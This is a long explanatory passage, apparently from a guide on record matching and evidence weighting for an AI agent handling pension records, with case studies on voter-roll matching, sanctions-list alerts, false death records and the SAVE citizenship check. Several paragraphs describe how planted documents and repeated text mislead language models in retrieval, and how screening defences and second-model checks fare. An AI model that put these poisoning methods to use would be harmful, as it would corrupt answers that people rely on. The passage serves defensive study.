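Tracing records to their sources can fail because the trail may be missing or false. Many organisations don't record where a flag came from, or know only the name of the company that sold it. Language models also give weight to provenance that nobody has verified, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). Anyone who can write a record's text can then give it more weight by claiming a better source. The system that stores the record should therefore label it with its source, and the agent should ignore any source claimed only in the text.

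Even a complete provenance trail doesn't give a likelihood ratio. Bara points out that it shows which reports come from the same source, but not how strongly their errors are related. The two organisations that confuse the same twins would pass the strict rule. It is probably best to check provenance first, then look for shared mistakes among sources that appear to be separate.

### A second model as a check

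An organisation that doubts its agent's conclusion may ask another language model to check it. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

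Later studies found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. By the formula above, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Some of the nine models were already old in 2026.

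In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including several of the strongest available in June 2026, on open-ended mathematics problems, where wrong answers can differ in many ways. On 5.2% of the problems, all 67 models failed, more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. The figure rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among the models could have produced a correct answer to any of them.

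Two errors matter most to the fund when they coincide, because nobody then notices either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models accept false claims 10% and 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model makes every error the better model makes.

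Choosing a model from another company lowers the correlation between errors, but may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 15 open models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

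They also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The fund could ask two models separately whether Marsh was alive on 20 November and whether he was dead that day. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses models that are wrong without contradicting themselves, so passing it is only weak evidence that the models share no errors.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions resembling their own, and that a checker from another model family was often more useful than self-checking. In Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of planted errors, and replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have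 come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models.

A new source of evidence can help much more than a new model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, using simulated agents that proposed actions such as changing a database or restarting a job. Two checks had to approve each action, and the researchers varied only the second.

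| Second check | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

The difference was largest when the shared source was out of date. Two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe actions when both read that source, but 7.3% when one read an independent copy. When every source was unreliable, even the best combination approved 41.4%. The checkers were small models with about four billion parameters. A new source did not help in a separate test on financial questions, which they could barely judge. No model can find a fact that is missing from everything it reads, but the exact rates probably won't carry over to stronger models.

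In the Marsh case, a second model that reads the register, the bank file and the bureau file would probably agree with the first. Asking the supplier which fields it matched would be more useful.

### Repetition and planted records

Repeating a statement can make a language model more likely to accept it, even without a second source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims about invented people and things. The models generally preferred a government source to a social media user, but when the same user's statement appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's.

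The models seemed to respond to the repeated text more than to the number of sources. They mostly kept their preference for the government when a single copy of the statement named two users. Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and giving it such a prompt reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, so an agent that reasons first might do better.

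An agent's memory can accidentally make one source look like several. If the agent saves a note about a bank's flag, then a summary of that note, a later search may return the flag, the note, and the summary. Before the agent weighs these records, the system should group them by original source and show each group once, while keeping any details that appear in only one record.

Someone may also plant false records. According to *RAGuard* (2026), a handful of false documents can mislead large models that answer from search results. Defences can screen documents when they enter the collection, when a search retrieves them, and when the model writes its answer. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) screens at all three stages, which reduced the success rate of planted documents from 79% to 1% in a test of 100 questions. The attacker in that test did not adapt to the defence, and the defence assumes that only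 a minority of the retrieved documents are false.

*GuardRAG* (2026) looks for suspicious groups of documents instead of judging each one alone. This works less well when a search returns only a few planted documents, because they form no clear pattern. It can also remove genuine documents that resemble each other for good reasons. For example, it might treat the bank and bureau flags as coordinated, though neither organisation meant to deceive anyone.

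Before a consequential action, it is safer for the agent to count related records as one source than to delete them. The agent doesn't have to decide whether the records agree because of fraud or because they share an ordinary feed, and a person can still read them. Counting them as one source doesn't protect against a single planted record that the agent trusts too much, so the fund also needs to control who can add records.

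### Do several agreeing records justify action?

The argument for acting when records agree is that each record is usually right and several are unlikely to be wrong at once. If three files each wrongly list a living member as dead 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same living member once in 8,000 cases. The Condorcet jury theorem is a similar result about votes. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they err independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

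The conclusion follows if the errors are independent. If all three files copied one match, the figure is 1 in 20, no matter how many more files agree. Bara cites work by Dietrich and List showing that the jury theorem's guarantee can also fail when all jurors rely on the same evidence, because competent jurors will then all reach the wrong verdict if that evidence is misleading.

Even if no two records are ever completely independent, this need not prevent the fund from acting, because partial dependence only reduces the weight of the second record. Copies have some value too, since three matching copies of a register entry make a copying error unlikely. They support the claim that the register lists a death on 3 November, but not the claim that the dead man is the fund's member.

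To test whether agreeing records are independent, the agent can ask whether one mistake would explain them all. For Marsh, one wrong link between Leeds and Bradford would explain both the bank's flag and the bureau's. It would not explain a hospital's record of the death under his national insurance number, or a report from his landlord in Leeds, who knew him and saw his body removed. If each of those had a likelihood ratio of 20 given everything the fund already knew, one would raise the probability from 0.18 to 0.81 and both would raise it to 0.99. The same calculation was wrong for the bank and the bureau because their flags were not independent.

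If the fund cannot trace two flags to their sources, it should treat them as copies of evidence it already has until someone can. The fund will sometimes discard real evidence and keep paying a dead member's pension a little longer, but that usually does less harm than stopping a living member's income because it counted one mistake three times.

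## How a wrong match leads to harm

Suppose the fund stops Jon Marsh's pension and he turns out to be alive. The harm happened in five steps, and the fund could have prevented or reduced it at any of them.

| Step | In the Marsh case | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| A false match | A program links the register's John Marsh to the fund's Jon Marsh at 0.72 | A higher threshold, or one more field to compare, such as a national insurance number |
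| A fact attached to the wrong person | The merged profile gives his status as "deceased" | Separate records, with the probability stored on the link |
| A rule that applies to the fact | The agent's instructions are to stop paying members who have died | A rule that also requires a minimum probability |
| An action | The December payment doesn't go out | A telephone call to Marsh first |
| A burden of proof | Marsh has to show that he is alive | A policy of restoring the payments at once and investigating afterwards |

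The early steps are easy to reverse. If someone deletes the link before the agent reads the profile, Marsh never learns of it. But by the time the payment stops, the fund may already have passed his new status to other organisations. Marsh will probably also have to meet a higher standard of proof, with documents that leave no doubt, even though the fund acted on a probability of 0.72.

### Crosscheck and the voter rolls

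The Interstate Crosscheck Program compared voter rolls across US states to find people registered in more than one. Each state received a list of its registrations that shared a first name, last name and birth date with a registration in another participating state. In 2012 the program handled more than 45 million registrations and flagged more than a million. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) estimated how many such matches were coincidences and how many involved someone who had voted twice.

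Goel and colleagues began with a national file of votes cast in the 2012 presidential election. An improbable 14% of the votes belonged to people supposedly born on the first of a month, a date that officials sometimes enter when they don't know the real one. The researchers excluded these records, along with those of seven states with poor data. Among the remaining votes, about 104 million, 763,133 pairs shared a first name, last name and birth date. To find out how many were double votes, the researchers calculated how many pairs coincidence alone would produce and subtracted that number.

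Take an invented group of 146 voters who share a first and last name and were all born in the same year. They form 146 × 145/2, or 10,585, pairs. If birthdays fell evenly across the year, one pair in 365 would share a birthday by chance, which makes 29 pairs. If the file has 31 pairs with the same birthday, about two of them are probably double votes. The general formula is

k = (m − Pc)/(1 − c),

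where k is the estimated number of double votes, m is the number of pairs with the same birthday, P is the number of all possible pairs, and c is the chance that two different people in the group share a birthday. Dividing by 1 − c is a small correction, needed because a pair that is really one person cannot also match by coincidence. Goel and colleagues made this calculation for every combination of name and birth year and added up the results.

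The researchers analysed each birth year separately because names go in and out of fashion, so people with the same name tend to be close in age. Birthdays are also unevenly spread within a year, since more people are born on weekdays than at weekends and women called June are often born in June. An earlier method that ignored these patterns would have found about 200,000 double votes in the same data, roughly ten times their estimate.

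The estimate was 21,724 double votes, or about one for every 35 matching pairs. Scaled up to the whole electorate, that is about one voter in 4,000. Even this is probably too high, because clerks sometimes mark the wrong registration as having voted. In one case, a woman in South Carolina signed the poll book beside her son's old registration instead of her own. A television station later reported that the son, by then a North Carolina state representative, had voted twice. Clerical errors in 1.3% of registrations would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. An audit of poll books in Philadelphia found that about 1% of the registrations not used to vote had an electronic record of a vote.

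About 97% of the matching pairs in which both registrations were used to vote belonged to two different people. But when Goel and colleagues counted all matching pairs, whether or not they were used to vote, most belonged to one person. This is because many people leave an old registration behind when they move, while hardly anyone votes twice. A match on the same three fields can therefore be good evidence of a duplicate registration but very poor evidence of a crime.

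For this second comparison, they used the list of 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck sent to Iowa before the 2012 election. In 34,900 of them, both states had the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. The table shows which registrations in these pairs were used to vote.

| Registration used to vote in 2012 | Digits match | Digits differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the one with the earlier date | 2,542 | 1,678 |
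| Only the one with the later or an unknown date | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 |

An Indiana law required local registrars to cancel an Indiana registration if another state had a later registration under the same name and birth date. Among the pairs with matching digits, cancelling the earlier registration would have prevented 7 double votes but removed 2,542 registrations that voters used to cast their only vote. That is 363 for each double vote prevented, which matches the "more than 300" that Goel and colleagues report.

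The ratio is rough because it depends on only seven double votes. In the 2014 data, it is 2,018 to 9, or about 224 to 1. Some voters would also have discovered the cancellation in time to register again. But as Goel and colleagues point out, even if double voting were ten times as common, the rule would still impede far more legitimate votes than it prevented double votes.

Nearly all of these pairs really were one person, since two strangers with the same name and birth date would share the last four digits only once in 10,000 cases. This ratio therefore doesn't measure false matches. The harm came from cancelling the registration that the person was still using. Comparing registration dates was a poor way to tell which one that was, because some states give the date when a voter first registered and others give the date when someone last changed the record. A voter who moves away and then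 returns may also get the original date back.

False matches would have made the result worse. In 26% of the pairs with known digits, the digits differed, so the registrations belonged to two people. If registrars had ignored the digits and cancelled the earlier registration in every pair, they would have removed up to 3,154 more registrations that someone had used to vote, bringing the total to about 800 for each double vote prevented. For the other 65% of Iowa's list, at least one state didn't have the digits, and a registrar often couldn't have told a good match from a bad one.

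A registrar could have avoided most of this harm by rejecting pairs with different digits, checking which registration the voter had last used, and writing to the voter before cancelling a registration.

### A name on a sanctions list

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021), the dealership refused to sell him one on credit and told him that a government "terrorist list" included him. In fact the list had only a similar name, which belonged to someone else.

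The label came from TransUnion, a credit reporting agency. It had compared its consumers with the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others, and added an alert to the file of anyone who was a "potential match". Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people in the same position, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

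According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, TransUnion compared only first and last names at that time. In the Marsh calculation, surname and first name together left the odds of a match at 1 to 1,400, and only the birth date made a match likely. Where the list and the credit file both had a birth date, comparing the dates would have removed nearly all the coincidental matches.

During the seven months the lawsuit covered, TransUnion sent outside businesses reports containing the alert for 1,853 of the 8,185 people. For the other 6,332, the alert stayed in the company's files. A jury awarded the class $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four.

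The Court held that only people who have suffered a concrete harm can sue for damages in federal court. The majority found that the 1,853 had suffered such a harm, which it compared to defamation. It found that the 6,332 had not, because their complaint concerned "the mere existence of inaccurate information in a database" (quoted in Law & Crime). The risk that TransUnion might later send out the alert was not enough. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote a dissent, joined by three other justices, based on how courts had historically treated injuries to private rights.

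The ruling decided who could sue and did not assess the quality of TransUnion's matching. It also gives organisations that store records little reason to tolerate false matches until someone uses them. Within seven months, TransUnion had sent the label to another business for nearly a quarter of the class. An agent that reads a customer's whole file before every decision would probably act on a false label sooner.

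The case also shows how people can overlook a warning about uncertainty. TransUnion's alert described a potential match, but the dealership treated Ramirez as though he were on the list. A salesperson with Ramirez's driving licence and the listed person's birth date could have settled the question in a minute.

Ramirez had trouble getting a loan, was embarrassed in front of his family and cancelled a holiday, according to the Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021). No other class member submitted evidence of similar harm, so it is unclear how typical his experience was.

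### Living people recorded as dead

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, keeps a database called the Numident that covers everyone with a Social Security number and includes dates of death. An extract, the Death Master File, goes to other federal agencies, banks and companies that check identities, so one wrong entry can reach many organisations.

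A living person can be recorded as dead in two ways, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). A technician may type the wrong Social Security number when entering a genuine death report, and so record the death for the wrong person. Or the agency may receive a false report from a relative, a bank or another government office.

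These errors need different remedies. Comparing the name and birth date with the number would catch most typing errors. It would not help in an invented case from the Social Security Advisory Board's *Social Security and the Death Master File* (2019), in which a clerk at the Medicare agency misreads a woman's hospital discharge date as her date of death. Every identifying detail in the death report is correct, so it matches her record. Only evidence about the woman herself, such as a later visit to a doctor, would show that something was wrong.

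Electronic state reports are the most reliable, partly because the system compares the name and number with the Numident before the death certificate is filed. About 70% of the deaths that the agency posted in 2019 came from these reports. The agency posted many of the others without proof of death, because it required proof mainly when a survivor claimed benefits. The person's own benefits stop as soon as the death is in the Numident.

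The Social Security Administration posted about 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, were wrong. That rate looks better than the "less than one-third of 1 percent" reported in *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025), but the errors affected more people than in any year from 2011 to 2017, when the agency made between 7,300 and 11,800 corrections a year.

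The rate fell partly because the agency posted far more deaths than the roughly three million it normally receives in a year. It has been filling gaps in old records, adding 17 million missing dates of death since early 2025, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026). If the extra deaths posted in 2025 were mostly old ones that produced few errors, the error rate among ordinary reports would be closer to 0.4%.

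All these figures count only the errors that someone has found. The Social Security Advisory Board explains that errors are usually found when the affected person visits a local office. Someone who receives no benefits and hasn't recently applied for a loan may not know about the error yet.

People wrongly recorded as dead can have their bank accounts closed, be refused credit, wait longer for tax refunds and struggle to find work. In June 2026 an Atlanta woman learned, while in the hospital recovering from heart failure, that the Social Security Administration had recorded her as dead, according to WSB-TV's *Atlanta woman says Social Security Administration mistakenly declared her dead* (2026). She lost her benefits and incurred tens of thousands of dollars in medical bills, according to WSOC-TV's *Woman loses benefits after Social Security mistakenly declares her dead* (2026).

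The agency can correct its own database fairly quickly, but other organisations may have acted on the old entry. The agency therefore gives the victim a letter to show to banks, creditors and doctors, which leaves the victim to repair the damage one organisation at a time. A better system would send the correction to every organisation that received the error and require it to reverse any action it took as a result.

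The agency also misses much of what it could learn from its mistakes. Between 2020 and 2024, 24,219 beneficiaries had at least one false death record. The SSA Office of the Inspector General examined a random sample of 175 of them and found that in 78 cases (45%), technicians had not documented why the death was recorded or why they removed the record. In two other cases, they had not updated the payment records to restore any benefits due.

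Without that history, staff may have nothing to warn them if the same person is reported dead again. The agency also can't tell how many errors are false matches and how many are false reports, so it doesn't know which remedy would help most. A pension fund should keep a rejected link on file, with the reason, so that its agent doesn't make the same match again.

### The harm from missed matches

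An organisation could avoid nearly all false matches by linking only records that agree on everything, but it would then harm people by missing true matches. Suppose a woman changes her surname and her hospital creates a second file for her. Only one file lists her penicillin allergy. A doctor who opens the other sees no warning and prescribes penicillin, which could kill her even though neither file contains a false fact about her.

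The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026) describes real cases of less dramatic harm, with the names changed. In January 2023 a state reported a beneficiary's death under a first name slightly different from the one in the Numident, as "Jinnie" is from "Ginnie". The system rejected the report, and the agency overpaid about $46,908 before the auditors found the case. Another report reversed the first and last names, and the overpayment came to about $83,018. The system doesn't alert staff when it rejects a death report, so these errors can continue for years.

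Missed matches can also cost the beneficiary money. One man's employer reported his wages under a garbled version of his name, and the system did not add them to his record. He and his wife received too little for two years, until a more flexible program found the match and the agency paid them about $1,900.

Some causes were trivial. One system could not match any surname with exactly seven letters. Staff knew about the defect in July 2015 and had not fixed it by August 2025. None of the systems had a documented assessment of the risk of either kind of error, so the agency had no basis for deciding how strict each system's matching should be.

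Missed matches are common too. According to an inspector general's release that Social Security News reprinted in 2025, the Social Security Administration's computer had rejected 1.4 million state death reports, of which an estimated 702,000 contained valid information. The computer rejected most of the reports because the date on which the state had checked the person's details differed from the latest date in the agency's records. The same checks stopped about 773,000 incorrect or duplicate reports, so removing the checks altogether would have been a mistake.

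The auditors concluded that better rules could have matched all 30 reports they examined. They had picked these reports by judgement, not at random, and did not measure how many false matches the new rules would create. Accepting small spelling differences is probably low-risk for death reports, because the system also compares the Social Security number and birth date, and the name mostly serves to catch a mistyped number. A wrong number would usually belong to someone with a completely different name, so accepting "Jinnie" for "Ginnie" gives up little protection. The same tolerance would be much riskier for a program like TransUnion's, which had only names to compare.

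### Who bears the errors

People with common names are the most likely to be falsely matched. In the group of 146 voters described earlier, each person could share a birthday with any of the 145 others. A person with a unique name has almost no such risk, though both may be told that the system has the same low error rate. Giving more weight to matches on rare names reduces this inequality, but Indiana's rule treated all names alike.

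Missed matches tend to affect people whose details change or whose names clerks often misspell. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* (2023), a validation study, reports that its program linked women correctly less often than men, and suggests the main reason is that more women change their surname at marriage. Among people whom the program failed to link correctly, 64.7% had completely different surnames in the two records. Compound surnames also cause missed matches. One of the SSA's systems failed to match a man because a prison had listed only half of his surname.

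Ethnic minorities often have higher rates of missed matches, though not everywhere. *Data Linkage* (2010) reviewed 14 studies that compared ethnic or racial groups. Seven found lower linkage rates for minorities and five found no difference. One Australian study found the reverse, because mothers born in Australia more often used private hospitals that didn't record their full names. This suggests much of the inequality comes from how organisations collect data, which they can change.

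More recent British research has mostly found the same pattern. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (2015) used data from children in intensive care to test the matching rules then applied to English hospital records. The rules had a false-match rate of 0.2% and missed 4.1% of true matches. Errors were more common among ethnic minority patients and those with missing data. In *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage* (2020), a study of mental health patients in south-east London, patients from every other recorded ethnic group were less likely to be matched than white patients, even though the population was very diverse.

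The hospital rules were particularly sensitive to postcode, so families that moved often also had more chances to be missed. *An approach to linking education, social care and electronic health records* (2019) reports that 17.5% of young mental health patients in South London had no match in school records. Some probably attended private schools, which the school data didn't cover. The study suggests that misspelt names and unstable housing may account for others.

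Most of this research concerns missed matches, because researchers can easily compare linked patients with unlinked ones. Finding false matches requires a reliable identifier that the linkage program didn't use, so there is much less evidence about which groups suffer from them. A group could have high rates of both errors if many of its members share a few surnames and clerks tend to misspell those names.

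A pension fund should measure its rates of wrong matches and missed matches separately for members who have changed their names, moved recently or have common surnames. Changing the match threshold would reduce one error but increase the other. The fund can reduce both by keeping former names and addresses on file and asking members for a national insurance number where one is missing.

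## How a correct match with an outdated or unsuitable record leads to harm

The fund could match every record to the right member and still stop a pension it should keep paying. A record can describe the right person as he was years ago, or contain something other than what the agent needs to know. In the United States, a federal check has flagged citizens as possible noncitizens because one of its files had not been updated to show that they had naturalised. An Australian welfare scheme caused similar harm by using tax records that were accurate but covered the wrong period.

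### Which records SAVE reads

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the American check, called Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). It dates from 1987, when benefits agencies needed a way to check immigrants' status. Election offices could use it too, but they rarely did because each search carried a fee, covered one person, and required an immigration number that election offices seldom have, according to Friedman and Orey (2026) in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*.

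In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give states free access to federal citizenship data. USCIS connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and later to the State Department's passport records. It dropped the fee and let states upload whole voter rolls and search by Social Security number, or just its last four digits. According to a department notice, SAVE now covers citizens by birth as well as naturalised citizens. An investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, published in February 2026, quotes a USCIS official as saying the agency tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

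SAVE checks Social Security records first, then searches other databases if those records suggest that a voter isn't a citizen. But as of December 2025, it could not search the department's own immigration files without an immigration number, which Social Security often lacks, according to Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* (the centre has sued the administration). SAVE therefore often couldn't search the files most likely to record a naturalisation. A USCIS employee gave Missouri officials much the same explanation.

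Social Security records lag because immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens. The Social Security Administration has historically relied on people to report the change in person, as Putterman (2026) explains in PolitiFact. Someone who naturalised in 2019 and has not visited a Social Security office since may still be listed as a noncitizen. The agency's information on people born in the United States is also incomplete, because it began recording citizenship only about 40 years ago, according to the Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025). Fair Elections Center's *Voting Rights Project* describes a letter in which the agency confirmed that its data are not reliable for checking citizenship.

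Some errors come from mismatched definitions rather than old data. According to The Washington Times (2026), USCIS said its most common mistakes involve two groups. The first were citizens at birth but were born abroad and never obtained an official record of their citizenship. The second came as children with permanent residence and became citizens automatically through a parent, but nobody updated their records. A search that finds nothing can establish only that there is no proof of citizenship on file, not that the person isn't a citizen.

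A voter file can cause the same kind of confusion. In July 2026, DHS claimed it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Groves (2026) reports in *Most 'noncitizen voters' DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most of them had applied to register but were still "pending" and had never been on the rolls. It is unclear whether the list came from SAVE.

### What Missouri and Texas did with the names

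Missouri used SAVE to check about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to doubt. In early November 2025, USCIS wrote to Missouri and four other states to say that some of the people it had flagged were citizens. Missouri then sent its counties updated lists and said it would verify the names itself. In the meantime, it told the counties to change the flagged voters' status so they could not vote.

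County clerks soon recognised neighbours and colleagues on the lists. In Boone County, the second name belonged to a man whom the clerk's staff had helped register to vote at his naturalisation ceremony. The election board in the city of St. Louis followed its attorney's advice and did not change its voters' status. In December, about 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

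A Missouri official asked USCIS why SAVE had identified one voter as a noncitizen in October and as a citizen later. USCIS replied that SAVE had gained access to passport data between the two searches. In January the state sent counties shorter lists and told them to restore the voters who were no longer listed. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 names to 133, and Boone County's from 74 to 33.

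Texas uploaded its entire roll of more than 18 million voters to SAVE and announced in October 2025 that the system had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens. The state passed the names to the counties and told them to investigate, then write to anyone whose citizenship they could not confirm. Some counties didn't know how to investigate, so they sent the letters without doing so. The Texas Tribune reported in July 2026 that voters who did not respond within 30 days lost their registrations, though they could regain them at once by bringing proof of citizenship to an election office or polling place.

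| | Missouri | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Voters checked | About 6,000 already in doubt | More than 18 million |
| Effect of a flag | The voter could not vote while the state checked | The voter had to prove citizenship if the county could not confirm it |
| Who had to resolve the doubt at first | The state | The county, then the voter |
| When correction began | January 2026 | July 2026 |

Missouri's rule was harsher at first because it suspended everyone on the list, including people with a passport at hand. But the state did the checking, so a voter could be restored without doing anything. Texas left people on the roll while they had time to reply, then removed citizens who had moved, ignored the letter or couldn't find their papers.

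Texas also had access to better evidence. Its Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, keeps copies of the documents people show to prove citizenship or lawful residence, and hundreds of the flagged voters had registered through it. The state did not ask the department to check the list until May 2026. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that 11 of the 97 people flagged in Travis County had already proved their citizenship to the department. In a later filing quoted by The Washington Times, the county put the number at 65.

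At the end of July, Texas told its counties to reinstate the voters whom the department's records had cleared. Nobody yet knew how many citizens had lost their registrations. By September, the state had confirmed that nearly 600 of the flagged voters were citizens and had referred 117 people for investigation, according to Contreras (2026) in *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*.

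Voters flagged as noncitizens can lose their registration, and Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, said at a conference that the agency also refers them for possible criminal investigation. An old entry in a Social Security file can therefore make someone a suspect before anyone checks it against a naturalisation certificate.

### Right about nearly everyone, wrong about a fifth of those flagged

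The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE's accuracy on 7 December 2026. SAVE flagged only 0.018% of the voters it checked as possible noncitizens, according to Stella's *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens*. At least 22% of those flagged were citizens. *Disputed federal system used to check voter registration is flawed* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that this estimate comes from four jurisdictions where the researchers had detailed data.

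These two percentages are easy to confuse. According to a summary line above Nissenbaum's article, SAVE wrongly flags at least one in five voters, which would be 200,000 people in every million. In the study, one in five of the people flagged were citizens, and SAVE flagged only about 180 people in every million voters checked. The table applies the study's percentages to a million voters, with two assumptions in SAVE's favor: it misses no noncitizens, and everyone it flags is a noncitizen unless someone has shown otherwise.

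| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 40 | 999,820 |
| Noncitizens | 140 | 0 |

On these figures, SAVE is wrong about 40 voters in a million, so it is right about 99.996% of them. All 40 are among the 180 people it flags, so 22% of its flags are wrong. The 99.996% figure is nearly useless for judging a flag, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.986% of the same voters.

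As with the returned letters in the first section, strong evidence of something rare can still often be wrong. SAVE flags all the noncitizens in the table and only one citizen in 25,000, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 25,000. But the odds that a registered voter is a noncitizen start at about 1 to 7,100, so a flag raises them to just 3.5 to 1.

Audits have repeatedly found that very few registered voters are noncitizens, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025). The fewer noncitizens are registered in a place, the more likely it is that a flagged voter there is a citizen. Friedman and Orey report that an audit of more than 2 million records in Utah found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones, or about 26 in a million. If SAVE wrongly flagged 40 citizens in every million there as well, about 60% of the people it flagged would be citizens,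 even though it would be wrongly flagging citizens at the same rate as before.

This may partly explain why results vary so much between counties. In Duval County, Texas, SAVE flagged three voters, and all three were citizens. In Moore County, six of the 11 people flagged were eligible to vote. But the numbers are tiny, and counties can also differ in how many naturalised citizens they have.

The mistakes also affect some voters more than others. Suppose one voter in ten is a naturalised citizen and all 40 mistakes concern them. A naturalised voter then has a 1 in 2,500 chance of a wrong flag, ten times the average, while a voter born in the country has none. In reality, some of the mistakes would also affect people born abroad to American parents. An average over the whole roll doesn't show which voters are most at risk, as is also true for people with common names.

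The 22% figure is a minimum, as Denton County, Texas, illustrates. SAVE flagged 84 voters there, and by February 2026 the county had determined the citizenship status of 26. Twelve had proved that they were citizens, and 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not, but staff had registered them anyway. The status of the other 58 was unknown. SAVE's error rate among the people it flagged was therefore between 14%, if all 58 were noncitizens, and 83%, if all were citizens. The elections administrator removed everyone who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, but said he feared that some were eligible.

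Counting only people who come forward with documents as citizens assumes everyone else was flagged correctly. The Bipartisan Policy Center says the true share of citizens among those flagged is "likely higher" than 22%. Some counties can't calculate a minimum share. Putterman reports that Polk County, Florida, had removed 69 people it confirmed as noncitizens, but could not say how many people SAVE had flagged or how many of those were citizens.

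SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states since May 2025 and flagged 28,635, according to a government filing quoted in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is 0.044%, more than twice the rate in the study, but the two counts may cover different states and dates, and may treat corrected flags differently. The 22% error rate comes from four places, and most of the 28,635 flags came from elsewhere, so applying that rate to the full list would not give a reliable estimate of how many were citizens (about 6,300).

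The department also claimed to have found a much larger number of noncitizens, 250,000, on the rolls of four states, but it later indicated to those states that the data were preliminary, according to *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026). Nevada officials said that 185 voters whom the department had identified as noncitizens were all citizens, according to *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada* (Rivas). The department's claims may not have come from SAVE, so they are not evidence of its error rate.

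The study concluded that SAVE performs poorly "as the sole arbiter" of citizenship but is useful as an initial screen. Narrowing a million voters to 180 saves a state a great deal of work and lets it examine each of the 180 cases properly. It is a mistake to cancel those registrations before doing so.

### The government's defence

Broderick acknowledged to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that SAVE can't always find the latest status of people born abroad, but he said it was up to the states to decide what to do when SAVE couldn't confirm citizenship. This is close to what the study recommends, but it works only if somebody checks the flagged records, and in Texas each office left that to the next. The secretary of state's office said it had not reviewed the flags because it is not an investigative agency. It sent them to the counties, many of which then asked the voters.

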